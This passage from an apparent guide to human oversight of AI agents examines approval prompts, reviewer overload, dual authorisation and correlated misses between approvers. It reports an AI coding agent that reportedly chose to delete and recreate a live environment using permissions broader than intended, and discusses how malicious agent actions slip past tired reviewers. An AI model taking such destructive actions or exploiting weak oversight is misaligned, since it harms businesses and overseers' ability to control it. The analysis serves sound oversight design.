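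These users had real systems to protect, and their approval did not prevent the harm. However, they chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, that alone could produce a higher figure for that mode. Neither percentage gives a catch rate, because nobody counted the harmful actions that users refused.

The losses at Bybit, Citibank and Citigroup also show that people with a lot at stake can approve a disastrous action. These cases became known because the approval failed, so they don't show how often approvers at those firms prevented a loss.

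Higher stakes would most likely help with some kinds of failure more than others. They might persuade people to do some checking who would otherwise do none, but only six of the 71 attempts in the hidden-defect study involved no checking. The programmers who ran an irrelevant test had already made an effort. To do better, they needed to know what could go wrong, and higher stakes would not have taught them that.

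Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Setting aside time to examine one important change is different from clicking through prompts, where testers' catch rate was 13.6%. It is closer to what the programmers did when they worked on code with hidden defects, though even the most skilled of them left about four defects in ten unfixed.

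## What time pressure and heavy workload do to checking

The programmers who looked for hidden defects spent roughly six to eleven minutes on each attempt. On a busy afternoon, the retailer's engineer might have two minutes for a request. "Overload" is a common name for her problem, but it covers four different causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Example at the retailer | What would relieve it |
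|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A payment must leave by 16:00 and the request arrives at 15:58 | Earlier requests or a later cut-off |
| Queue | Forty requests are waiting, none of them urgent | More approvers or fewer requests |
| Repetition | The engineer has already approved 200 similar deletions today | Automatic rules for routine actions |
| Rarity | One request in a thousand is bad | Sorting that removes most of the harmless requests |

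Time pressure and heavy workload usually occur together in a working day, so observing busy people cannot show which one made their checking worse. Experiments can separate the two, but most of the relevant ones tested something other than the approval of an agent's actions.

### A deadline on one decision

The clearest evidence that deadlines make people accept bad advice comes from an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which turned red when the time ran out, although they could still answer.

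In an experiment with 316 people, participants who saw the recommendation from the start followed 41% of the inferior or wrong recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. With the timer, their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41, but their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, presumably because most of the advice they followed was good. The retailer could see the same pattern if nearly all requests are harmless, because a hurried approver's overall accuracy would stay high even as she missed more of the bad ones.

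An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, had a less clear result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They followed 56% of bad recommendations with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked against the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which made the difference between the blocks smaller. If approvers behave the same way, those who handle urgent requests in the morning could still rush in the afternoon, when they have more time.

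Wrong AI estimates can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, a participant who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side when given a wrong AI estimate.

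That rate of about 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often people followed wrong advice. The countdown did seem to make the mistakes larger. In these cases, participants' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, though 19 cases per group is too few to be sure. Across all the images, participants moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate when hurried.

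Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, similarly found that people under time pressure relied more on a system but were not significantly more likely to accept its errors. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of trials after two seconds' viewing and 14.8% after ten. The system's errors misled people at every viewing time, but with only two errors at each, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of time pressure.

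Whether automated advice comes before or after a person's own inspection may explain some of the disagreement. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only for people who had no aid. In a related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure reduced overall accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for bags that contained a target and 4 points for bags that did not, so time pressure mainly caused misses.

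By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that people followed an AI's suggestions more when they had longer to make their final decision. Swaroop and colleagues explain that these participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's. They could keep that answer when hurried, but an approver who has not formed a view has only the agent's proposal.

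Relying more on an aid can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time overruled a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. That helps if the aim is a high average score, but an approver's job is to stop the few actions that the agent gets wrong.

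A permission prompt most resembles the experiments in which people saw the advice before answering, because the agent has already chosen the action. When the advice came first, time pressure did harm in the luggage task and in the larger puzzle experiment. For its few most dangerous actions, the retailer could ask the engineer what she would do before showing her the agent's proposal. In the puzzle experiment, hurried people who answered first followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for hurried people who saw the advice first, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

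All these experiments tested advice about puzzles, images or faces. There is very little direct evidence on people approving an agent's actions against an imposed deadline, and most of it comes from practitioners' accounts of their own behaviour. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another admitted approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish. These accounts make the effect plausible but cannot show its size. The approvers in Yan's experiment took only about eight seconds per decision without time pressure, so a one-minute limit might change nothing for simple requests but a great deal for a complicated deletion.

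### A long queue

A queue has no deadline of its own, but it can create one. Suppose one approver needs five minutes per request on average, requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she opens a request:

average wait = minutes per request × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of her time that the requests fill.

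| Busy share | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 11% |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 44% |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 67% |

If the retailer's approval requests expire after 15 minutes, an approver who is busy 80% of the time will find many of them expired. She also has a strong incentive to skim, because everyone waiting would notice faster approvals but nobody would see what she had stopped reading. If she is busy 90% of the time, spending four minutes on each request instead of five would cut the average wait from 45 minutes to about ten.

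*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each approval. When the load is too high, the organisation can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. Pausing agents is the safer default for the retailer, because tidying its database can wait another day.

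The most detailed evidence on rising workloads comes from code review, in which a programmer examines a colleague's proposed change before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers over 28 months at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

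The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of changes tripled, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review became thinner:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

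The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. This is consistent with people having a fixed capacity for careful reading and approving the rest. But the study did not vary queue length experimentally, and the company introduced automated reviewers during the same period. Some people may have stopped commenting because a tool had already raised the point.

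Studies of other organisations differ on how people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, their reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance.

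### What reversals can and cannot reveal

He and colleagues found that the proportion of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, even as output doubled. If thinner review had let more bad changes through, that proportion should have risen. They also found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes in the next one or two weeks.

This counts against the simplest prediction, that doubling reviewers' work soon produces visibly broken software. A change is reversed only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and chooses to undo it. A sudden, large increase in serious defects should have led to many more reversals.

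Slower or less visible harm would not show up in the proportion of changes reversed. A programmer may fix a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and the check for bug fixes could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files. Other defects go unnoticed for months. The proportion also hides growth in the total number of reversals. According to the researchers' model, reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 as developers' output rose by a factor of 1.8 with their use of AI. The researchers accept that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain.

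The steady rate also does not show that overloaded people still reviewed well. The automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people no longer looked for. Human review may also have caught few serious defects to begin with, in which case reducing it would make little difference.

The result is even harder to apply to an agent that acts on live systems. Unlike a code change, the disclosure of a customer list can't be reversed, so a count of reversals would miss it. At the retailer, the deletion of customers_2019 would look successful until the refund program ran at the end of the quarter.

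### Repetition

Studies of browser warnings and other security dialogs, which Salerno and colleagues review, show that repeated exposure can reduce attention (habituation) and that a warning's design affects how people respond. Habituation might develop more slowly with AI agents, because their requests vary more than browser warnings, which are usually much the same each time.

The closest experiment with an AI agent is Anthropic's, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It gives a hypothetical example of two systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500, and argues that a malicious action late in the 500 is likely to get past the reviewer.

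People would disagree about which actions to refuse even without the fatigue of a long session. In the same paper, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

### Rarity

Most experiments on rarity involve visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This differs from habituation because an approver may expect a request to be harmless even if they have never seen it before.

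Some of that expectation is reasonable. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, L the loss from approving a bad one and D the cost of refusing a good one. An approver who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should refuse when

(chance of seeing this evidence if the request is bad) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the request is good) > ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (D ÷ L)

In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were unrequested, so (1 − b) ÷ b was about 1.6. If one request in a thousand is bad, the ratio is 999. If each kind of mistake were as serious as in the experiment, an approver would need evidence about 640 times as strong as Yan's participants needed before refusing. A fully attentive approver could therefore let through suspicious requests that Yan's participants would have been right to stop.

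The size of the possible loss should change the approver's decision. If a mistaken refusal costs the retailer £10 in delay, the right-hand side is about 100 for an action that could lose £100. She should then approve unless what she sees is at least 100 times as likely for a bad action as for a good one. For a £60,000 payment, the right-hand side is about 0.17, and she should refuse unless what she sees is at least six times as likely for a good payment as for a bad one. An approver who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may apply the more relaxed standard to the large payment too. The gateway can reduce this risk by keeping large payments out of the queue of minor requests.

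In an agent session, it is hard to separate the effects of repetition on checking from those of the rarity of bad requests. A tester who saw Anthropic's dangerous command after 50 prompts had answered more prompts than one who saw it early, and had also seen a longer run of harmless ones. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary session length and the share of bad requests independently. The difference matters in practice because a rest break might restore attention but would not make bad requests more common.

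### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. It also accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish a careful approver from a careless one. Suppose three people each answer 10,000 prompts, 100 of them bad:

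| Approver | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every bad action | 100 | 200 | 97% | 100% |
| Matches the catch rate of Anthropic's testers | 14 | 286 | 97% | 14% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 3% |

The refusal rate limits the share of bad prompts a person can catch. If 10% of prompts are bad, someone who refuses 3% of all prompts can catch at most 30% of the bad ones. But nobody knows how many of Claude Code's prompts deserve refusal, so the limit for its users is unknown.

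The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent offers. They may well read plans more closely, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they want to change one step or add a requirement, while there is little to object to in a request to list the files in a folder.

People may also decide in advance which kinds of work to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined software projects that accept some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that people chose what to review based on risk. By February 2026, the overall share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes.

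The users' settings are more worrying than the approval rate. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so nobody approves their actions one at a time. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows every Python command is broader than it may look, because Python can delete files, send data and start other programs.

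Even these figures do not prove carelessness, because someone who runs the agent on a disposable copy of a project has little to protect. They do mean that the 97% covers only the prompts that users still chose to see. If users had switched off mainly harmless prompts, the remaining ones should have been riskier and the refusal rate higher. But broad rules also remove prompts for dangerous requests, so switching prompts off could have raised or lowered the refusal rate.

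### When practitioners say they check less

The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues help explain these choices. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. About 21% approve requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

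Trust has a similar effect, as 32% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably. This is reasonable when the next task resembles the earlier ones. Relying on the agent's record would not have protected the retailer, whose agent could have correctly deleted a hundred unused tables before it reached customers_2019.

About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent's request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, a high approval rate could reflect quick decisions about harmless requests and slower ones about the rest. Self-reports cannot confirm that they do, and respondents would still decide quickly on a harmful request that looked routine.

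In the survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey did not isolate the effect of deadlines, and this was its closest question. A longer deadline would help someone who is short of time, but someone with too much to read needs a shorter display.

The developer with three hours to deliver still planned to test the finished program before releasing it, which is an option for code but not for a payment or an email.

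Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a click may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a lasting preference. If the retailer's gateway began allowing deletions automatically after the engineer had approved 50 in a row, approvals she gave in a hurry one afternoon could become a permanent rule. She should have to create any standing approval deliberately, when she is not trying to clear a queue.

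## Setting up dual authorisation: rules, signatures and arithmetic

Two actions on the retailer's list need two approvers: paying a supplier £60,000 and deleting the only backup of the customer database. The gateway needs exact rules about who those two people can be, how long they have to decide and what happens when one of them is away. Some settings would protect the retailer less than a single approver would.

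### Who may approve

Google calls its version of the rule multi-party authorisation, and *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains why the company uses it. A second person can stop a mistake, and an employee who plans something malicious risks being caught and disciplined. An outside attacker has to compromise a second person or get a harmful change past them. The approvals also leave a record for later investigations.

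A useful approver understands the action and is free to refuse it. For the backup, the retailer should therefore require approval from one database engineer and one person from a team that depends on the data, such as refunds.

It is harder to ensure that approvers feel free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. The retailer could also avoid pairing people with their own managers.

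Permission to approve an action can be separate from permission to perform it. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, only a "super admin" in its Workspace office software can review a change to two-step login, but there is a separate privilege for reviewing changes to session settings. If the retailer's finance manager can approve payments but not start them, someone who steals her account cannot start one either.

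The list of approvers needs the same protection, because anyone who can edit it alone can add a second account of their own. AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval* (2026) requires the existing team to approve any change to its members or to the number of approvals needed. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, similarly requires every approval policy to cover changes to the policy itself, as Classmethod's guide to the feature explains.

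### Whether the person who instructed the agent counts

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to pay Harlow Packaging £60,000. She knows what the company ordered, so she might notice a wrong amount. But she already wants the payment made. If she is dishonest, or someone has stolen her account, counting her as one of the two approvers leaves only one other person to stop the payment.

Products differ on whether the requester's own approval counts. Snowflake asks for two approvals by default and lets the requester give one of them, so a requester and one colleague are enough. GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked its Copilot agent for a change, and another reviewer must approve it (*Review output from Copilot*). Without that rule, a developer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it as if it were a colleague's work.

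The retailer should follow GitHub's rule for both of its actions. The gateway can still ask the buyer whether the payment matches her order and refuse the payment if she says no, but it should not count her answer as one of the two approvals.

### Why a second AI agent is not a second person

Since September 2026, administrators on GitHub have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number a code change needs. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says the option is off by default, and that new changes to the code cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. If a project requires two approvals, turning the option on can mean that only one comes from a person.

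An attacker who can start one of the retailer's agents can probably start another, so requiring a second agent's approval may not make an attack any harder. The second agent can also make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both run on the same model. And an agent has no job to lose, so the deterrent that Barrett and colleagues describe doesn't apply. The retailer should require any automated check to pass in addition to the two human approvals.

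In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a payment standard that counts an agent as a signer. When an assistant agent acts for a user, releasing the user's money requires the assistant's signature and one more, from either the user or an underwriter, which insures the outcome. They call this a 2-of-3 rule with the assistant as a mandatory signer. Unlike an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, it does not let the user and the underwriter release the money without the assistant.

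The argument for using the underwriter is that it loses money if it approves bad risks, and it can answer when the user is away. In one example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and requires a $1 deposit from the agent making the exchange. The user signs to pay the premium, but the $10 can then be released without him signing again.

The assistant asked for the money, so its signature is little evidence that the payment is right. That leaves one independent approval. An approval from the underwriter shows that a firm was willing to insure the payment, not that the user wanted it. Under Hua and colleagues' override, a user who declines insurance can also accept the whole risk alone. The design is therefore not dual authorisation, though it may work well for sharing losses.

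### Whether approvers see each other's decisions

Dynamic, which makes software for logins and digital wallets, shows each approver the earlier decisions and any attached notes. A note such as "I checked this invoice against the order" could save a colleague some work, but she might also rely on it and skip her own check, in which case two people have approved the invoice and only one has checked it.

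In Dynamic's system a single refusal rejects the request immediately, so a later approver can only see earlier approvals, which may reassure her but can't warn her of a problem. The retailer should send the request to both people at once and hide each answer until both have replied. This adds some work, since the second person may review a request that the first would have refused, but refusals are rare.

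### How many people to choose from

AWS recommends a threshold of at least two approvals. The size of the group that can give them mainly affects how often two people are available. Suppose each approver answers in time for 80% of requests, independently of the others:

| Rule | Requests that get two answers in time |
|---|---|
| Two named people | 64% |
| Any two of three | 90% |
| Any two of five | 99% |

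A larger group also gives a thief more accounts to steal and a persistent requester more people to try. The gateway should choose two people from the group for each request and bring in a third only to replace someone who doesn't answer, not someone who refuses.

### Expiry and absence

Snowflake's requests stay open for three days by default and 14 at most. A long period suits colleagues in different time zones, but the target may change in the meantime. Zhu and colleagues designed their optional comparison of the target's state for such delays.

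A very short period can leave too little time for both approvers to open a request. Under the queueing assumptions used earlier, two approvers who have separate queues and are each busy 80% of the time would both open a request within 15 minutes only 31% of the time. The retailer should allow several hours for a two-person request, or put such requests at the front of each queue.

Approvers will sometimes be ill or on holiday, and AWS's system treats no response as a rejection. This blocks some legitimate work, but approving automatically after a delay would let an attacker succeed by waiting for a holiday. AWS classes approvers as inactive if they have missed two or more requests or can no longer log in. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a test request every 90 days to find inactive approvers. The test doesn't measure whether those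 who respond would notice a bad action.

### Rotation

NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. If the gateway picks two people at random from five, there are ten possible pairs, so two particular conspirators have a one in ten chance of being assigned the same request. But if they can cancel and resubmit it, they have a 65% chance of being paired within ten attempts. The gateway should therefore assign the same pair when a similar request returns.

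Rotation can also bring in people who know less about the action. The retailer should rotate database engineers with other database engineers, and refund staff with other refund staff, so that each pair keeps both kinds of knowledge.

### Emergency override

An approval system can break, or refuse every request after a faulty update. Google keeps a "breakglass" mechanism, named after fire alarms, that bypasses normal authorisation. Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use, testing the mechanism regularly and restricting it to the team that keeps the service running. For Google's zero trust network, it should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security. Relying on these rooms brings back the trust in location that zero trust was meant to remove, but locks and guards compensate for it.

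Google's teams may review the past week's overrides at their regular meeting, where colleagues can spot someone who repeatedly opens a resource without needing it. Frequent legitimate overrides suggest that staff lack a safe, ordinary tool for the job.

Emergency actions can still require two people. Google, for example, can require a colleague to approve each command in an emergency session, which is faster than the usual code review. At the retailer, nobody needs an override to refuse a payment, and deleting the only backup is never urgent. The override should therefore cover restoring service but neither of the two-person actions, and no agent should be able to use it.

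### Separate signatures and threshold signatures

The executor must verify that two people approved, and the simplest way is to count separate signatures. Each approver signs the same stored record with her own passkey, and the executor checks each signature against a list of approvers' public keys. It must count people rather than keys, because an engineer with a passkey on her phone and another on her laptop could otherwise approve twice. If anyone changes the record after the first signature, both people must sign again.

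A threshold signature is a single signature that several people produce together. Software divides a private key into shares so that, for example, any two of three people can sign together but none can sign alone. The division works because it takes two points to fix a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line has a randomly chosen slope of 5, the three shares are 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 2×5 = 17 and 7 + 3×5 = 22. Anyone with the first two shares can calculate the key as 2×12 − 17 = 7. Someone with only the 12 learns nothing about the key, since the slope could have been anything. Real systems do this with enormous numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. To sign, the participants combine partial signatures instead of their shares, so nobody assembles the whole key.

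| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the executor checks | Two signatures and a list of approvers | One signature and one public key |
| Who approved | The signatures show it | The signature usually doesn't show it, so a separate log must |
| Rules such as "one engineer and one person from refunds" | Easy to add | Harder, because ordinary shares are interchangeable |
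| Replacing an approver | Change the list | Issue new shares, often without changing the public key |
| Works with a system that accepts only one signature | No | Yes |

The retailer should count separate signatures because it needs to know who approved, it wants people from two teams, and ordinary passkeys cannot produce partial signatures. A threshold signature makes more sense for a bank or blockchain that will accept only one signature. Neither method affects how carefully the signers read. Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction, and their signatures were still valid.

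### How often two approvers both miss

Suppose each approver misses a share m of bad actions. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a share m × m of those actions. Their misses are usually related, though, because a well-disguised action is hard for everyone to spot.

To include this, write 1 when an approver misses a bad action and 0 when she catches it. Multiplying the two approvers' numbers gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the share both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Both averages are m. A quantity that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has variance m(1 − m), so a correlation of r between the approvers makes the covariance r × m(1 − m). Therefore:

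share both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

When the correlation r is 0, the two people's misses are unrelated, and when r is 1, both miss exactly the same actions. The miss rates below come from Anthropic's coding experiment and from the people in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action, but the correlations are illustrative.

| Each approver misses | Pair catches if r = 0 | Pair catches if r = 0.5 | Pair catches if r = 1 |
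|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 40.4% | 84% | 72% | 60% |

The second approver raises the catch rate by m(1 − m)(1 − r). Unless the two tend to miss different actions, this gain is at most 25 percentage points, and it reaches 25 only when each misses half of the bad actions. A second approver adds little if both are very poor or if both are very good, since very good approvers leave few bad actions to be caught. The formula assumes that each person checks as carefully as they would alone.

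#### False refusals

If either approver can stop a request, each good action has two chances of being wrongly refused. If each approver independently refuses a share f of good actions, together they block 1 − (1 − f)² of them. Yan's reviewers refused 5.9% of the necessary actions, so two such reviewers would block 11.5% if their false refusals were independent, or 8.7% if they had a correlation of 0.5. In the comparison of four approval displays, people using the most informative display wrongly refused 14% of good actions. Two independent approvers with that rate would block 26%.

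#### Quorums that ignore refusals

A quorum lets an action run as soon as enough people approve, whatever the others say. This can reduce false refusals, but it badly weakens the check. The table assumes that everyone answers and that their mistakes are unrelated. "No veto" means that two approvals are enough even if someone else refuses.

| Rule | Catch rate if each misses 86.4% | Catch rate if each misses 40.4% | Good actions refused if each refuses 5.9% |
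|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 13.6% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Both of two | 25.4% | 83.7% | 11.5% |
| All of three | 35.5% | 93.4% | 16.7% |
| Any two of three, no veto | 5.0% | 64.2% | 1.0% |
| Any two of five, no veto | 0.2% | 33.0% | Under 0.1% |

If any two of five approvers can authorise an action and none can veto it, a bad action goes through when just two of them are careless. Even the more attentive approvers, who each catch 59.6% of bad actions alone, would catch only 33% as a group. The retailer can have a group of five so that enough approvers are available, provided that one refusal stops the request.

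### A test with paired data

Anthropic's experiment gives a direct look at correlated misses, because a person and an automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the check missed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 5% is wide, from about 2% to 11%, but it is still below 13.6%. People and the check both missed 110 commands, compared with the roughly 100 expected if their misses had been unrelated.

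Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone, so the person added 0.6 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

The correlation between the two checks' misses was only 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14, because one check misses 11% and the other 86%. When miss rates differ this much, the correlation can be misleading, so the retailer should look at how many of one check's misses the other catches.

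These results describe a person paired with a classifier. Two people could overlap more, since they share habits and training, or less, if they know different parts of the business.

### Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and inattentive approvers

Requiring two approvers helps most against problems that rarely affect either of them. If each approver has a 1% chance of having her account stolen in a year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of both accounts being stolen that year is 0.01%. Inattention is far more common, so a second approver helps much less. If each approver misses 86% of bad requests, and their misses are unrelated, both will still miss about 75% of them.

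By the same formula, if the thefts have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of losing both accounts is about 0.5%, half the risk to one, so the hundredfold improvement shrinks to twofold. Barrett and colleagues describe a common cause of correlated thefts. Everyone in a large company tends to approve requests on the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For its riskiest operations, Google also has the requester confirm on a phone with tighter security. The phone doesn't protect against a dishonest requester, so Barrett and colleagues suggest combining it with a second person's approval.

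AWS (2026) asks approvers for a six-digit code before it accepts their vote. This stops a thief who has only a logged-in browser. But AWS sends the code by email, so a thief who can also read the approver's email can enter it.

Under a one-approver rule, an attacker who steals an approver's account can approve anything, so the catch rate is zero. Under a two-approver rule, the attacker also needs an honest colleague's approval, and the catch rate is 1 − m, which is 13.6% or 59.6% at the two miss rates above. When both approvers are honest but inattentive, adding the second raises the catch rate by only 5.9 or 12 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The same comparison applies to a dishonest insider, and having to involve a colleague may also deter them.

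This is why companies justify the rule mainly by the danger of one person acting alone. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* gives the example of a criminal who takes over an administrator's account and disables the keys needed to read a company's data. Google says its controls limit what one employee can do, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by mistake. At the retailer, dual authorisation protects well against a buyer who invents a supplier, but poorly against a false invoice convincing enough for two tired people to approve.

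### Amazon's sign-off rules

Amazon required a second person to authorise some changes after an outage in December 2025, and press reports say it extended the practice in March 2026. Reporters linked the outages to AI tools, but Amazon disputes much of that account.

The December outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which excerpts press coverage, unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Two people normally had to sign off Kiro's changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

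Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Among other safeguards, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

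*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents at Amazon's shop in one week in March, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that wrong delivery times on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

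The same documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people must review each change, engineers must record it in an internal tool, and it must pass automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But Roytburg reports that an early version of an internal meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents,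 and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

The denial and the reported reset may both be accurate, because the two-reviewer rule covers changes to particular systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, since nobody has to establish how much of a change came from AI. A second reviewer could have caught the advice from the old wiki only if they knew the page was out of date. The number of reviewers made no difference to the 5 March change, which reportedly skipped the approval process. Deployment software that required the reviewers' signatures before running would have stopped it.

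## Does a second approver catch what the first one misses?

No published study appears to have compared one approver with two on an AI agent's actions. In the recent approval experiments, including Yan's and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, every participant decided alone. The nearest evidence comes from pilots, plant operators and nurses who check in pairs, and it is mostly discouraging.

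*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside health care: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Most of the studies were only fair in quality, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Still, the results give some reason to doubt the joint-miss formula's assumption that each approver checks as carefully as she would alone.

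### Crews in a simulated cockpit

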